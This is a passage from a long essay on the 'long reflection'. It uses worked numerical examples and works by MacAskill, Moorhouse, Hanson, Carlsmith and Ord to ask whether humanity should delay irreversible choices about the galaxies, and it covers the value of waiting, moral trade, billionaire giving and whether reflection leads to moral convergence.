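Waiting has no option value if people learn nothing relevant from it. The OECD makes this point about ignorance that research cannot resolve, and it applies equally to a moral question that has no answer or that nobody can answer. The foundation's 70% reliable literature is a milder case, in which the reader learns something but not enough to change her decision.

Learning is also useless if nobody acts on it. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of an ice-cream seller who is too lazy to reserve a beach stall in any weather, so a forecast is worth nothing to him. A civilisation could have the same problem if the people who owned the spaceships ignored what the philosophers concluded. The book's formula for the value of moral information assumes a perfectly rational decision maker who does what she judges to be best. It therefore gives an upper limit on that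 value for a society in which the people who reflect are not the people with power.

People also don't need to wait before making a choice they can easily undo. They can act now, enjoy the benefits, and change course if they learn they were wrong. Most choices lie between fully reversible and fully irreversible. As the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes, their effects may fade by themselves, or people may be able to undo them with some effort.

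Suppose the civilisation could switch from the crowded plan to the sparse plan later, losing 10 points of value. There is a 20% chance that the quality view is right and that reflection reveals it, in which case switching yields 90. Starting the crowded plan now is therefore worth 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 78, and a safe wait is worth only 2 points more. A 2.5% risk of a failed wait would cancel this gain. The argument for a long reflection is strong only for choices that are very hard to undo.

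### How much could a mistake lose?

In the worked example, the wrong plan loses everything. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that mistakes nearly this large are easy to make. They measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future, one that humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two, and a "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5.

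Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any one time, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is thriving, and animals suffer very little. This future might still contain a serious mistake that none of its inhabitants would notice. For example, they might own digital minds that should be free, or leave galaxies empty where trillions more people could have flourished.

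Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how one mistake can ruin so much by treating the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If there are N independent factors and every score is equally likely, the expected value is (1/2)^N. With five factors this is about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48.

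This model makes waiting much more attractive in the worked example. Suppose the civilisation faces five independent questions like the choice between the crowded and sparse plans, and a mistake on any one of them loses everything. Choosing now is worth 0.6⁵ × 100, or about 8. Waiting, with a 50% chance of finding each answer, is worth 0.8⁵ × 100, or about 33. The chance of getting through the wait that would justify waiting falls from 75% to 24%, so a 10,000-year wait is worthwhile at any annual hazard below about 1 in 7,000.

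The result depends heavily on how many factors there are and how independent they are. The factors are probably correlated, since a thoughtful society would tend to get many of them right and a careless one would get many wrong. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times what it is when they are independent.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, raises another objection. Scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, and it is easy to imagine humanity producing one. If the wrong plan in the worked example were worth −100, choosing now would be worth only 20 and a successful wait would be worth 60, so the required chance of coming through would be one third. But a wait can also end in a terrible future. If a failed wait were worth −100 as well, the required chance would return to 75%.

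*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares the gain from a better future with the gain from survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and would achieve 10% of its potential if it did. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best future's value, while ensuring that humanity achieves its full potential if it survives would add 72%, or 36 times as much. A civilisation that is already safe would have even more reason to focus on improving its future, if it knew how.

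### If an ordinary good future is good enough

Many people would be delighted with the common-sense utopia and would see no need for anything better. If they are right, a civilisation can achieve nearly everything of value without first answering the hardest questions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures are nearly as good as the best one by its standards, and "fussy" if very few are. They argue that most plausible views are fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, as it does under totalism, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a society that filled every reachable galaxy could fall far short, because the best use of matter and energy is probably many times better than almost any other.

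A view can limit how much value there can be without being easygoing. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which is probably full of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to come close to it, so in practice value still grows in proportion to humanity's resources.

The limit might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, and one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on good. A miserable one would then get more than halfway to the limit on bad, so a civilisation with 10²² stars would fall short of a mostly-great future if just one of its solar systems were miserable.

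The view becomes easygoing if people subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then a future with millions of galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction, and, strangely, adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

These are serious problems for easygoing views, but fussy views have problems too. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone might reasonably be more confident that this is wrong than that any theory about how to add up value is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, and they mostly set aside views on which some futures can't be compared. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion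 thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the pain removed might be such a future.

On an easygoing view, reflection can gain much less. Suppose the civilisation in the worked example had a third plan, an ordinary good future worth 90 on both the quantity view and the quality view. It could have 90 immediately, while a wait with a 50% chance of finding the truth would be worth 95. The required chance of getting through the wait would rise to about 95%, so a 10,000-year wait would be worthwhile only if the annual hazard were below about 1 in 185,000.

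### Putting moral views on one scale

All these calculations treat 100 points on the quantity view as worth the same as 100 points on the quality view. Neither view justifies this. Each can be used to rank the plans and compare the differences between them, but neither includes a way to convert its points into the other's.

*Moral Uncertainty* shows how much the exchange rate matters with an example about eating chicken. Someone thinks a unit of human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare, but suspects that they might matter equally. Equality could mean either that animals matter 10,000 times more than she thought or that humans matter 10,000 times less. If she gives equality a 50% chance, she should avoid chicken on the first interpretation but can go on eating it on the second.

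Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same problem when they compare whole futures. They give equal credence to three views, which differ in whether good and bad have limits:

| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

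They then compare two policies. A cautious policy has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious policy has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. If the figures in the table are already on a common scale, the cautious policy scores about 0.5 and the ambitious one about −333.

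But the view with no limits and the view with a limit only on good both count suffering without limit, so it is natural to treat the worst future as equally bad on both. That requires multiplying every figure in the "no limits" column by 10,000. The cautious policy then scores about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667, so the ranking reverses.

Under a third method, which gives each view the same spread of values across possible futures, the two policies come out nearly equal. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the scale in the table because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the table's scale, people should have responded by giving the view with no limits less than a billionth of its previous weight, which seems absurd.

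The same choice affects the worked example. Keep the crowded plan at 100 if the quantity view is right, but let the value of the sparse plan, if the quality view is right, vary:

| Value of the sparse plan | Best choice now | Value of choosing now | Value of waiting | Required chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | crowded | 60 | 62 | 97% |
| 100 | crowded | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| 150 | either | 60 | 90 | 67% |
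| 200 | sparse | 80 | 110 | 73% |
| 1,000 | sparse | 400 | 430 | 93% |

Above 150, the best immediate choice switches from the crowded plan to the sparse one, even though nobody's credences have changed. Waiting is most attractive when the two plans are closest to a tie. When one view's stakes are much larger, that view nearly settles the decision in advance, so reflection adds less. How to compare the two views is itself a hard value question, but a civilisation needs at least a provisional answer before it can decide how long to reflect.

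## What abundance changes

The third premise is that wealth makes people more likely to act on what they learn from reflection. The usual argument for this starts from diminishing returns. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, and a tenth adds hardly anything. Helping others does not pall so quickly, since the thousandth child to receive a vaccine benefits about as much as the first. Someone who cares even slightly about strangers should therefore give away most of her money once she has enough of it. In a note to his essays, MacAskill expresses the idea as

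U = f(x) + y,

where x is what a person spends on herself, y is what she spends on others, and each extra unit of x adds less than the one before.

Suppose her satisfaction is √x + 0.001y, where x is the dollars she spends on herself each year and y is the dollars she gives away. She keeps the first $250,000 of her income, because beyond that point another dollar spent on herself adds less than the 0.001 she gets from giving it away. With an income of $1 million she gives away 75%, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.975%. If she cared only a tenth as much about others, she would keep the first $25 million but still give away 97.5% of $1 billion.

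Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill accept part of this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They expect people to spend a larger share of their resources on others as they get richer. But they note that very rich people will spend most of their money on whatever they tire of most slowly, which may not be helping others.

### Wants that never run out

Some selfish wants have no natural limit. One person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, and another might want as many shrines to herself as possible. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives the example of "collecting galaxies like stamps". Competition can also make wants limitless, because two rivals who each want the bigger monument can keep building forever.

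One such want overturns the result above. Suppose the woman in the example also likes owning galaxies, and every dollar she spends on them adds 0.002 to her satisfaction. She will now spend $62,500 a year on ordinary comforts and the rest on galaxies, and she will give nothing to others however rich she becomes.

Ideological wants can be just as unlimited, and the people who have them may sincerely believe they are helping. Someone might devote a fortune to spreading a religion or preserving a nation's culture without asking whether this is the best use of it.

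The returns from helping others might also diminish as fast as the returns from helping oneself. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln x + b ln y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she gives away. She then gives away the same share of her income, b/(1 + b), whether she is middle-class or a billionaire. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests people today often behave roughly this way. When they learn that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar, they very rarely shift money to it from their other spending.

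### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires provide a rough test of whether abundance makes people more generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that would yield $800 billion a year without reducing anyone's fortune. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount. Within rich countries, the share that people give to charity hardly rises with wealth and may even fall.

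The $50 billion figure is an indirect estimate. People with more than $30 million in assets gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires own around a quarter of that group's wealth. MacAskill calculates that billionaires give $40–50 billion if they give at the same rate as the rest of the group.

More recent figures give a similar result. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List* puts billionaires' wealth in 2026 at $20.1 trillion, which would yield about $1 trillion a year. The research firm Altrata counts only $15.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Giving has probably grown too. The 50 biggest American donors gave about $16 billion in 2024 and $22.4 billion in 2025, according to The Independent's *Top 50 US philanthropists donated $22.4 billion in 2025* (2026). If giving by billionaires everywhere rose by the same proportion, it would now be about $70 billion a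 year, or 7% of the $1 trillion yield.

Lifetime giving is also low. Forbes found that the 400 richest Americans had given away the equivalent of 4.6% of their wealth, and that 40% of them had given less than 1%. The figure is only 14% even for the country's 25 leading philanthropists, according to TBS's *America's most generous givers*.

But billionaires reinvest most of the other 94% of their potential income, and MacAskill thinks philanthropy may account for 20–50% of what they actually spend. The annual figures don't distinguish billionaires who reinvest in order to give more later from those who will never give. Fortunes can also grow faster than their owners give them away. Fortune (2026) reports that the novelist MacKenzie Scott has donated more than $26 billion and is still worth nearly $37 billion because of the value of her Amazon shares.

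All this is weak evidence about people who might be a million times richer than today's billionaires. They might run out of things to want for themselves, although new technology will give them new things to buy. Still, the figures suggest that if there is a level of wealth at which most people turn to helping others, it is higher than a billion dollars.

The low share matters less for the reflection itself, because thinking is cheap. $50 billion a year would pay for 250,000 philosophers at $200,000 each. A rich civilisation could easily afford to work out what it should do with the galaxies, but it is much less clear that the owners of the galaxies would then do it.

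### Long views win

Even if wealth doesn't change what people want, those who care about future generations may come to own more of it over time. Most people prefer to have things sooner, so they save less than they could. People who care about future generations have more reason to save and invest, and perhaps to have more children. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this possibility under the heading "long views win".

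Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth. Patient people spend one percentage point of that return, so their wealth grows by 4% a year. Everyone else spends three points, so their wealth grows by 2%. If the patient start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 240 years and 99% after about 470. They can do this without persuading or coercing anyone, and a 10,000-year reflection would give them far more time than they need.

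But the same arithmetic works for anyone who is patient. A dynasty that wants to own as many galaxies as possible, or a sect that wants to fill them with believers, has as much reason to save as an altruist does. If the sect starts with a tenth of the altruists' wealth but lives more frugally, so that its fortune grows by 4.5% a year while theirs grows by 4%, it will overtake them after about 480 years. Patience might also be a moral mistake, if future benefits matter less than present ones. And if people make the major decisions soon, those who are patient won't have time to get rich first.

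In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson expects competition to favour longer and longer plans, until the most powerful actors care about the distant future and can plan for it. Hunter-gatherers planned little further than the next hunt, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations can manage a few years. Hanson admits that these long-term planners may fight over which direction to take, and that their preferences may differ from those of ordinary people. He still welcomes the change because he fears that otherwise nobody will look after the future.

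On an easygoing moral view, meaning one that many likely futures would satisfy, it may be enough that someone is planning for the future. But on a fussy view, which few futures would satisfy, a group that plans carefully for the wrong future could waste almost as much as people who never plan.

### Does security make people kinder?

Wealth might change people's values. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that moral concern depends partly on how threatened people feel. Where disease, scarcity and violence are common, they argue, people tend to distrust outsiders, but in safer conditions they can care about strangers and even animals. Results from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981, fit this account. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that values generally shift from "survival"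 towards "self-expression" as societies industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge.

They doubt that the trend will continue on its own. Liberal values may have spread because they help economies that rely on human labour, in which case they might lose their advantage once machines do the work. Wealth also gives people more power to do harm. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many groups of people have gained rights by protesting and going on strike, which farmed animals can't do.

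Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* offers a less flattering explanation of generosity in good times. It suggests that our ancestors could store very little for bad times except allies and a good reputation, so they evolved to spend more on things like charity, morals and medicine when life was easy, partly to impress one another. Compared with their world, our whole era is a good time. Wealth also reduces the harm from mistakes, so people can live long, happy lives while acting on wildly false beliefs. Hanson thinks no other era has been so deluded in ways that matter.

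He also expects the good time to end. If incomes doubled every century, they would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but our galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so growth must stop. Population may then catch up, because groups that have many children, such as the Hutterites, will make up more and more of humanity. He predicts that unless strong central controls prevent this, most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence but be basically happy.

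A civilisation that stayed on Earth while it reflected would reach its limits much sooner. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach Ord's estimate of the Earth's capacity, about 10,000 times today's use, in about 465 years. For abundance to last through a 10,000-year reflection, people would have to limit their numbers or their consumption. One reader of Hanson's essay expects whoever is in charge to restrict births once they start to cause problems.

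Hanson's point about delusion is harder to judge because he offers an evolutionary story with no data to test it, and he counts "non-adaptive values" as delusions along with false beliefs. A value is adaptive if it helps people to survive and have descendants, but that doesn't make it right. Someone who has two children when she could have had eight, or who spends her savings on a campaign to help caged hens, may be making no moral mistake. Abundance protects her from the consequences of her choices, just as it protects people with false beliefs. It gives people room to improve their values but puts little pressure on them to do so.

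### Sharing the galaxies

People who have enough to share may not need to agree on values. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more.

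Even people with opposing goals can benefit from a trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it, their donations would roughly cancel out. Both might prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this idea to the universe. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority are totalists, who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the totalists every other galaxy within reach. One galaxy is ample for a common-sense utopia, so the majority would get nearly everything it wanted. The totalists would give up one galaxy in about 20 billion and get 99.999999995% of what they wanted. If the two groups instead took half the galaxies each, the totalists would lose half the value they cared about, and the majority would gain almost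 nothing.

Such a deal could make a long reflection almost unnecessary. In the earlier worked example, a civilisation had to choose between a crowded plan and a sparse plan without knowing which was worth 100 and which was worth 0. Suppose that, on the quality view, a single galaxy of the sparse plan is worth nearly 100. The civilisation could then use one galaxy for the sparse plan and the rest for the crowded plan, and get nearly 100 whichever view is right, so waiting could add almost nothing. But if value grows in proportion to resources on both views, dividing the galaxies equally is worth only 50, less than the expected 60 from choosing the crowded plan at once.

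Trade therefore works best between people who want different things. Some may care most about the Earth and its surroundings, while others don't mind how far away their galaxies are. Some may want benefits soon, while others may be happy to wait or to gamble on regions that aliens might already occupy. People can also create something that suits them all. For example, a group that values only bliss and another that values mainly wisdom could found a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

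Moral trade has only a short track record. In 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of Americans look for someone in another state to swap votes with. For example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a swing state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Repledge, a site that would have let Democrats and Republicans cancel out their donations and send the money to charity, closed before it arranged any trades. Ord presumes unresolved legal questions were the reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could make such deals much easier by finding them and drawing up contracts that nobody can break.

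### Where bargains break down

Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible have little to offer each other. If each starts with half, trade can at most double what it gets, and only if they find a way of using galaxies that is almost ideal for both. According to Forethought, a hundredfold gain would require something almost ideal for 100 different value systems. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two faiths that want to fill space with the worship of different gods can't find a use of the galaxies that suits both, but either could make a deal with an environmentalist.

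Abundance adds to this difficulty because people who have satisfied their ordinary wants are left with those that have no limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a rough guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up only about 1% of the people who want unlimited resources. Altruists will then compete with the other 99% for the distant galaxies.

Selfish people may still value some of the same things. Forethought gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of herself 1,000 times as much as a shared good, such as a civilisation of flourishing people, and doesn't value anyone else's simulations at all. Acting alone, each person will fill her galaxy with simulations of herself. But if they all agree to devote their galaxies to the shared good, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of something she values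 a thousandth as much, which makes her 1,000 times better off by her own standards.

Getting everyone to contribute is difficult, because each person would do even better if she kept her own galaxy and let the others contribute. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If 90% is enough, many people will hope the others sign without them. Someone might even alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax everyone to fund the goods people vote for. Even then, people might not choose the most widely shared goods. A nationalist who values her nation's good 100 times as much as humanity's would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people of all nations.

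Bargains of this kind also require many people to have power. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and each values simulations of herself 5 billion times as much as the shared good. If they can coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good. If one person owns everything, she spends nothing on it, because nobody else has anything to contribute. A small ruling group is also less likely to include anyone with the right moral views, so there may be nobody to bargain for those views.

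Distance doesn't help people who object to a practice wherever it happens. Suppose the totalists fill their galaxies with digital minds that are happy to work as servants, and the majority in the Milky Way regards this as slavery. Living in a utopia wouldn't make that slavery acceptable to the majority. Ord points out that people who follow strict moral rules can still trade if they don't have to break those rules themselves. Trade becomes much harder when they insist that nobody else break them either.

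If the majority can settle the matter by voting, it may ban what the minority values most. MacAskill compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as a ban on some of the best experiences available. Voters who only mildly dislike something can ban it without giving up anything, whereas in a trade they would have to outbid people who care about it far more.

Threats make bargaining dangerous. A fair trade leaves both sides better off than no trade would, but a threat works by making it worse to refuse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat millions of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. Even if Bob agrees and no animals suffer, he has fewer resources for the things he values than if Alice had never approached him.

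If Victoria makes a trade with Paul to get him to give up meat, she has to trust that he would not have given it up anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Trades can also be hard to tell apart from threats. If people can profit by abandoning harmful plans, some will make such plans in order to be bought off.

A few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. MacAskill calculates that if good and bad things count equally, the future loses at most two percentage points of its value, one because those resources do no good and the other because they do harm. But if bad things count 100 times as much, the harm outweighs the good people do with the other 99%, and the future is worse than extinction. Threats do damage even when nobody carries them out, since people who refuse to make them may lose most of their resources to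 people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that groups with different values could agree on a stable legal system that prevented this.

They still think trade is the most likely route to a near-best future. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, his estimate is 5–10%.

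The best time to bargain over the galaxies may be before people become extremely rich. While they still have ordinary wants, a small share of the galaxies would give them most of what they care about, and they might gladly let others have the rest. Once those wants are met and only insatiable ones remain, they will ask for much more. But people who bargain early have had less time to reflect, so they may give up things they would later value. A permanent division of the galaxies is also the kind of choice that a long reflection is meant to postpone.

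## Whether longer reflection gives better answers

People who put off dividing the galaxies until they have thought harder are betting that the extra thought will improve their decision. It might not, because they could agree on something false, or agree on the truth and then ignore it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call an outcome that avoids both failures "WAM-convergence". The convergence is widespread (most people with power share a moral view), accurate (the view is right about what makes the future good) and motivational (they care enough to act on it).

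WAM-convergence requires an unusual motivation. People must want to do whatever is best, and be ready to change their plans if they find they were wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this wanting to promote the good *de dicto*. Many people instead want to help the poor or support a friend, and would carry on even if they learned that something else mattered more.

If WAM-convergence were likely, it would hardly matter who ended up in charge, because even a dictator would eventually work out what was valuable and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not believe this, though a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay did.

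The fourth premise is only that answers improve with time, which is a weaker claim than WAM-convergence. But on a fussy moral view, a slightly wrong plan can lose almost all the possible value, so a near-best future requires something close to WAM-convergence.

### Reasons to expect agreement

A lot of moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could settle the matter. Other disagreements come from errors of reasoning that people would admit once somebody pointed them out. AI should be good at finding both kinds of mistake.

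History is also encouraging. Over the last few centuries, prevailing views about slavery, civil rights and the status of women have improved, and democracy has become so respected that most undemocratic countries claim to be democracies. Parfit hoped for much more progress because so few people had studied ethics systematically. Bostrom suspects that human brains are badly suited to the subject, and in a passage that Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, he compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, better minds might find the subject much easier.

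Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people today mostly agree about things that are useful for almost any goal. For example, hedonists and desire-satisfaction theorists both want people to be healthy, but that agreement will matter much less once everyone is healthy.

Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. These may all have been changes for the better, but they are weak evidence that reflection leads people to agree.

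People also judge moral change by the values it gave them, so any society's history will look to it like progress towards its current values. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, people might hold much more authoritarian values today, and they would presumably call that progress.

This objection does not apply to every case. Defenders of slavery often relied on false claims about the people they enslaved, and correcting a false claim is an improvement by anyone's standards. But the objection still applies to hard value questions, which remain even when people agree on the facts.

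Even by a fixed standard, the record is mixed. A totalist might regret that families have become so small. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people enjoying life in a rich democracy. On many other views, the growth of imprisonment and factory farming would count as steps backwards.

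Future reformers also cannot always rely on the protests and strikes that helped many groups win their rights. A digital mind designed to enjoy servitude would never complain, and people who were never created could not complain.

### Walks that start close together

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people agree on moral questions today because they have reflected too little to have had a chance to diverge. They compare this to two people walking in straight lines from the same spot. After 10 metres, the two will be at most 20 metres apart, whatever directions they chose. After 100 miles, a difference of one degree in their directions will put them almost two miles apart.

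They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through the space of possible views. Suppose two people start with the same view, and each repeatedly moves one step in a random direction. After n steps, the typical distance between them is about

√(2n) steps,

which is 14 steps after 100 moves and 141 after 10,000. On this model, a longer reflection produces more disagreement.

The gap between the two people eventually stops growing if something pulls them both towards the same view. For example, if each move also takes them 1% of the remaining distance to the view with the best arguments, the typical gap levels off at about 10 steps, however long they continue. If each person is instead pulled towards a different, distant point, they will end up roughly as far apart as those points are.

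Most of the disagreement about convergence is therefore about whether such a pull exists and where it leads. A bias that all humans share would make people converge just as well as the truth would, but on the wrong answer.

### If there is a moral truth

Moral realists can expect reflection to move people toward the correct view, because the arguments for it should be stronger than those for its rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes shared beliefs more likely, but they think it also makes people less likely to act on them. If the moral truth does not depend on what anyone wants, we have little reason to expect it to resemble what people want. It would probably seem weird, or even alien, to most people.

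Philosophers disagree about how moral beliefs affect motivation. Internalists think that anyone who believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. If internalists are right, people can protect their interests by avoiding moral arguments, as some do when a conversation turns to charity. Externalists think someone could believe this and feel no reluctance to steal. If so, a whole society could learn the moral truth and carry on as before.

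Good advice might not persuade people of what they would conclude after long reflection. A woman buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that, after ages of reflection, she could no longer justify favouring him over a stranger. She will probably still buy the present. An AI could explain the arguments to her, but an argument that would persuade her after a million years of study may not persuade her in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

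But the priest's distant descendants do understand online privacy, because each generation had to learn only a little more than the one before. A moral change too great for one lifetime may be possible over forty lifetimes. That would be a reason to prefer centuries of ordinary life to a burst of very fast thinking, although small steps can also lead away from the truth.

On some versions of realism, goodness is a quality of certain experiences, and anyone who has those experiences might recognise it, whether they are a human, an alien or an AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this view but are not confident in it. They add that humans might be unable to have the best experiences without ceasing to be human.

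The testimony of people who have had an experience can also be hard to interpret. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines machines that induce bliss. People who spend time in them regularly come to believe that machine-induced bliss is the highest good. They may have discovered something that everyone else has missed, or they may be addicted, but they would be sure it was a discovery in either case.

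Realists may also find that there is no single best answer. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that genuine values can be incompatible. Athens offered its citizens wide political participation and freedom from interference, while Sparta demanded compulsory military service. If each way of life achieved something good that the other had to give up, more thought would clarify the choice but not settle it.

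### If there is no moral truth

An anti-realist can still hope to learn something from reflection. Carlsmith discusses idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if she would value it after an ideal process of reflection. On this view, people can be wrong about their own values. For example, a man who devotes himself to making his puppy happy is making a mistake if the puppy is a mindless robot, because he would stop caring if he knew.

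It is much harder to say which process is ideal. An ideal process seems to require full information, which no human brain could hold. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off microscopic mirrors. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he cannot explain their appeal to his former self. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe considers a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but he would also agree with whatever values a thorough brainwashing had given him.

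Information also doesn't settle conflicts between a person's values. One of Carlsmith's characters believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and he cannot work out which by logic alone. His choice might depend on the order in which he reads books and meets people.

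He could use the method of reflection he likes best. But he might be as torn about methods as he is about suits, and he might reject a method once he saw which of his values it would make him give up. He could instead use the method he would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular, because almost any process can produce people who approve of it.

It is also unclear when reflection should stop. If someone suggests that ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. A realist can at least say that reflection has lasted long enough when it reaches the truth. An anti-realist has no such stopping point, so for her the choice between Ord's centuries and MacAskill's million years is partly a choice about what to value.

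Moorhouse and MacAskill think that without a moral truth, even people who agree about almost everything would end up wanting different futures. Two classical utilitarians both want as much happiness as possible, but they also have to agree on what happiness is and which possible experience contains the most of it. There are so many possible experiences that the two are extremely unlikely to choose the same one just because they share human preferences.

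Defenders of convergence can reply that such differences might shrink as people reflect. Thoughtful people might treat their own intuitions as weak evidence and move towards the average of everyone's views. Carlsmith allows that many methods might lead to roughly the same result. A reader of his essay suggests "baby steps". People would first make changes that almost anyone would trust, such as removing the threat of catastrophe, and the slightly wiser people who resulted would choose the next change. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable, but the reader admits that the hard questions return once the obvious improvements have been made.

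Even partial agreement could be very valuable, because reflection could rule out many terrible futures without identifying the best one. Carlsmith doubts that many of the people he might become would want to fill the universe with helium or torture cats, whatever else they disagreed about. Ruling out such futures might be nearly enough on an easygoing moral view, where many different futures are close to the best possible, but on a fussy view, where few are, most of the possible value would still be at risk.

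Moorhouse and MacAskill advise someone who expects no convergence against seizing as much power as possible, even if nobody else will promote exactly what she values. If she started with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold during her life, they estimate that she would secure about a millionth of the value she could achieve with total control.

If humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, she could do better by helping everyone. If survivors would achieve 10% of humanity's potential, as assumed earlier, raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would add a millionth of the best future's value, and she could plausibly do more than that. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think people should act mostly as if broad convergence is possible, although they don't count on it.

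### Ten thousand years in an afternoon

If reflection mainly requires a great deal of thinking, it may not take long. Stocker cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental computations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second, enough to repeat all human thought a million times. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person will be able to run billions of reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought. If reflection were that fast, waiting for it would lose hardly any galaxies and expose people to very little danger, although Stocker points out that they might make irreversible mistakes while building the computer.

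In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Philosophers rarely need experiments, so AI could speed up their work more than it speeds up laboratory science. Evolution did not select humans for skill at philosophy, which presumably came as a by-product of general intelligence. AIs might acquire it in the same way, and developers could also train them for it directly.

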